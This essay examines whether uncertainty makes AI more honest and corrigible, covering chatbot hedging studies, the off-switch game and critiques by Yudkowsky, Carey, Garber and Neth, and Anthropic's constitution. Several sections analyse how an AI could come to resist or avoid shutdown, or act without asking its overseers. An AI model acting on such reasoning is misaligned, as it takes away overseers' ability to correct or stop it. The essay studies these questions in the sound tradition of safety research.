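The main objection to machines that admit doubt is that the admissions may be wrong, ignored or tiresome, and there is some evidence for all three. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, before they selected the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, the two were unrelated, but people believed the wording anyway. They ranked right answers above wrong ones only 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with just the statement of confidence, slightly worse than people who had read ordinary explanations. A chatbot that hedges indiscriminately could therefore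 do more harm than one that never hedges, because people learn to distrust its good answers along with its bad ones.

The exam-takers noticed the model's doubt but mostly gave the same answer as the model anyway. Constant hedging would also be tiresome. Kalai and colleagues imagine a chatbot announcing that it is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday. The welders who had to feel their way along the arm for each signal had a similar complaint.

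The reply is that doubt helps when it is accurate and tells people what to do about it. The armbands did this by showing the teacher which part to repeat. A chatbot could similarly name the one date in a biography that it couldn't confirm, or leave it out. Under Kalai and colleagues' scheme, a model would answer plainly when its confidence passed a threshold and otherwise answer "I don't know", which would also spare users the running commentary. The reply seems right to me about accuracy, but none of these experiments compared specific doubts with vague ones.

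Nearly all the research on chatbots also concerns uncertainty about facts, whereas Jackson writes mainly about uncertainty over what people want. Kalai and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the chatbot answers about mobiles. They leave such cases out of their theory because nobody can spot the mistake from the question and answer alone. A chatbot could avoid it by asking which kind of phone the user meant, but the usual tests give no more credit for asking than for "I don't know".

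## Does doubt about its goal make a machine accept being switched off?

Jackson doesn't name the preliminary studies behind her claim in Skeptic that uncertain AI "likely will be open to being shut down". The obvious candidate is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote. The paper proved that a robot unsure of what a person wants can have a good reason to let that person switch it off. It included no experiments with people or machines. The proof concerns an idealised robot and holds under stated conditions, so its support for Jackson's claim depends on how nearly real machines and people meet those conditions.

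### The off-switch game

The proof uses a type of model called an *assistance game*. In the simplest version, a person and a robot share one score, but only the person knows what earns points. The robot starts with a *prior*, a probability for each thing the person might want, and revises it as the person acts. Russell points out that this differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning because the robot's presence affects what the person does. People may act to teach the robot, and the robot can interpret their actions as teaching.

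The off-switch game reduces this question to one decision by a robot. The robot can take a planned action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. Throwing them out is worth +10 if its owner wants a clear desk and −20 if the owner still needs them. The robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the owner wants a clear desk. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the owner to decide, and the owner always judges correctly, it throws out the papers only when the owner doesn't need them, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6.

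Now suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that the owner wants a clear desk. Acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so the robot now gains little by waiting. If the owner also makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time in either direction, waiting is worth only about 9.4, so the robot throws out the papers without asking.

| Chance that the action is good | Owner's error rate | Act at once | Switch off | Wait |
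|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 99% | 0 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 5% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.4 |
| 60% | 5% | −2 | 0 | 5.3 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version of the first two rows. If the owner always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The robot waits because the owner's decision contains information it lacks, so it doesn't need an instinct for obedience. If the switch went off at random, waiting would gain it nothing.

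Human error weakens this *deference*, the robot's readiness to be corrected or switched off. In the example, a robot that is 99 percent sure stops deferring once its owner's error rate passes about 2 percent, while one that is 60 percent sure would defer up to an error rate of about 43 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always defer. They imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

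Designers could make the robot very unsure of its goal, and it would defer more, but it would also be less useful. A robot that asked about every sheet of paper while tidying a desk would save its owner little work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has many actions to choose from.

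Later work has kept the core of the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended it to other beliefs and patterns of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concluded that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot must have some uncertainty to leave its off switch alone. That supports Jackson's objection to fixed objectives. But uncertainty is only a necessary condition in that paper, and the third row of the table shows an uncertain robot that doesn't wait.

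### When the robot has finished learning

As a robot learns what its owner wants, it will move from the top row of the table towards the second. This is harmless if it has learned correctly, since its owner would rarely want to stop it. The danger is that a capable machine will finish learning and be wrong about what its owner wants.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this into an objection. In its example, an AI has three theories of what people want. When the AI starts acting on one of them, its programmers try to switch it off, which suggests that this theory is wrong. If the AI can only guess between the other two or let itself be switched off, it may well choose to be switched off, because the programmers know which theory is right. But by its own estimate, it would do better still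 to stay on, learn from people which theory is right and pursue that goal itself. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off long before it has finished learning.

Convincing the AI that it can't learn any more from people wouldn't help either. It defers to them only because it can learn from their behaviour, so if it thought it had nothing left to learn, it would have no reason to let them switch it off.

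Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given the right one a probability of zero, so an AI with a broad enough prior never would. While it was still learning, the AI would act cautiously and ask permission, and it would still do better to announce an action and wait unless the action was guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that, even without certainty, the AI will stop asking once it no longer expects to find evidence worth collecting.

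Russell told Jackson that a machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent. That isn't enough to answer Yudkowsky, because doubt affects a machine's behaviour only while it can expect more evidence. A permanently uncertain machine therefore defers to people only if they can keep reducing its uncertainty.

Russell has grounds for thinking that a machine's doubts about its goal can last. People's preferences change with experience, so last year's evidence goes out of date. New situations also raise new questions. A robot that has learned exactly what its owner wants done with old bank statements may be unable to predict what the owner wants done with a box of letters from a dead relative. The robot could therefore come to defer less on routine decisions but defer again on unfamiliar ones, which is roughly what people would want from a good assistant.

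This works only if the robot interprets the new evidence correctly. Astral Codex Ten similarly says that Yudkowsky's argument holds if the machine can end up with a wrong picture of human wishes that no evidence will correct, and that Russell's holds otherwise.

### When the robot's model of people is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a simple mistake could produce such a picture. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The person knows which value is correct and advises the robot. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

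The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because both 2 and 54 are greater than 1. Even if it has learned which kind of person it is dealing with, it draws the wrong conclusion from that. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and the risky action is disastrous. These disasters lower the average by 2.5 points, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, people would be better off without the robot. Adding a shutdown command doesn't change this, because the faulty robot expects a better result from carrying on than from stopping.

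If the engineers instead hard-code the robot to stop when told, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one. The average result is then 0.9. Carey therefore argues that stopping should depend on one small module that engineers have checked, not on every part of the robot's picture of human values being right.

A hard-coded stop isn't a full solution either. Carey shows that it fails if a faulty robot can avoid the situations where the command applies. A large reward for stopping doesn't solve the problem, since a robot that works correctly would also stop and do no useful work.

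Defenders of assistance games can answer that Carey's robot isn't uncertain enough, because it has doubts about the person but not about its own scoring. Other researchers have proposed that a robot should follow orders for a trial period and check how well its model predicts them, which might expose a sign error. Carey replies that each such check catches some mistakes and misses others, and that no computer could reason through every possible set of human values. Russell also argued in the exchange with Yudkowsky that small errors would do little harm, since people would still get at least 99.9 percent of what they could have had if the machine's goal were 0.1 percent off. That argument doesn't cover a reversed sign, which is not a small error.

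### When the robot and the person see different things

In the original game, the person knows everything that the robot knows. But a machine that reads faster than its owner and has more sensors would often know things the owner doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. Russell is a co-author, so this criticism comes from inside the research programme.

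In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has obtained a piece of code and knows whether it is the legacy kind, written for 1.0, or the modern kind, written for 2.0. Neither knows what the other knows, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values:

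| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where a crash is possible, and agree on 2.0. The average result is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. So even when the person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal, the best policy sometimes has the assistant act without asking.

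Telling the person more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, an assistant whose owner knows only the first digit of the version number always asks before running code. When the owner knows the full number, the best plan has the assistant run one kind of code without asking. The average result still rises from 1 to about 1.33.

Garber and colleagues argue that this can be a problem even if people get better results on average, because a score rarely captures everything people care about. An owner might accept a few undeleted files in return for always making the final decision, and the table doesn't account for that preference.

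Garber and colleagues also show that if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or the assistant can pass on everything it has seen, there is always a best plan in which the assistant defers every time. In the file example, the assistant would only have to say which kind of code it had. This gives some theoretical support to Jackson's wish for machines that are open with people, although the result concerns sharing information about the world. Partial disclosure doesn't always help. Adding one message to a limited vocabulary can turn an assistant that always defers into one that hardly ever does. Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common outside their examples.

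### What sort of reasoner the proof needs

The philosopher Sven Neth questions the theory of rational choice behind the proof. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Alice's answer might mislead Rob, for instance because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. If this happens more than about 1.2 percent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

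Neth accepts that Rob is right not to ask in this case if Rob's prior is reasonable, just as the car is right to ignore the toddler. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to write down human preferences correctly, and a good prior over those preferences is probably just as hard to write down.

The proof also assumes that the robot maximises its average score and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may reasonably refuse free information, in case the information misleads it. No computer can do exact Bayesian revision in complicated cases, so real machines will approximate it. Neth argues that if a machine allows for any chance of revising its beliefs badly, it will sometimes expect to do better by not learning.

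Designers could respond by building only machines that maximise the average. Neth calls that reasonable but sees a drawback, since many people are wary of worst cases and may want machines that share their caution. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes another solution. It keeps uncertainty as a condition for deference but drops the assumption that one precise score can describe what a person wants. Alice may be unable to rank a quiet hotel against a central one, and Rob should be able to represent that.

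Neth disputes that uncertainty guarantees a machine will accept being switched off, but Jackson claimed only that uncertain machines would "likely" accept it. Her claim would hold for a robot that nearly always deferred. Neth replies that nobody has shown failures to be rare, and that a single failure might be irreversible. Deferring nearly always may be good enough for a household robot, but it is much less reassuring in a machine that could permanently alter the climate, an example Neth takes from Russell.

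### From theory to working systems

To solve an assistance game exactly, a robot must plan for every belief it might come to hold, which is usually far too slow. The Berkeley robot arm that learned from a push avoided this by acting on its single best guess.

Two papers from July 2026 look for better shortcuts. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again with Russell, study a person and an assistant who work together over many rounds. The person can see the state of the world, but the assistant sees only what the person does. The paper's algorithms bring the pair close to at least 63 percent of the score the best joint plan would have earned. The shortfall per round from that level roughly halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. The researchers also prove that no practical algorithm can guarantee a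 higher percentage in general.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a robot and a person building a shape together out of blocks. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the person wants shape A and a 20 percent chance that they want shape B. A block at the side fits both shapes, but a block on top fits only A. The person wants B and puts a block at the side.

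A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone reasons that someone building B would certainly make this move, and someone building A would make it half the time. Its estimate of the probability that the person wants B rises only to 33 percent, so it goes on to build A, and the person has no move that would stop it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes the person chooses moves to inform it. Someone who wanted A would have shown it by putting the block on top, so the robot switches to B at once.

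A better model of the person made the robot easier to correct, without any increase in its initial doubt. But the method is exact only for tasks in which one move can identify the goal, and the person can steer the robot only towards shapes already on its list.

Developers train chatbots by rewarding good outputs, and a post on Astral Codex Ten argued that this process has no natural place for uncertainty about human goals. Russell replied that this was a problem for deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that engineers can program directly. Four years later, developers still build the leading models with deep learning.

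Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried another way to make a model accept oversight. In "Claude's new constitution" (January 2026), it published a document that it uses in training. The document cites a worry much like Russell's, that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. But instead of leaving the model to calculate whether to defer, it says Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over its other ethical aims, during the present phase of AI development.

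In the example of the old papers, such a priority makes the robot wait, which loses it about 0.3 points if it is rightly 99 percent sure and its owner errs 5 percent of the time. If the true chance is only 60 percent, waiting saves it 7.3 points. Always waiting therefore does better on average if there is more than about a 4 percent chance that the robot is this overconfident. Its designers can allow for that chance even if a faulty model keeps the robot from doing so.

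The constitution is closer to Carey's hard-coded stop than to the off-switch game, but it isn't code. It mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, and reserves firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Carey wanted a small module that engineers could verify before anyone relied on it. Anthropic has to train the priority into a model and then test whether the model follows it.
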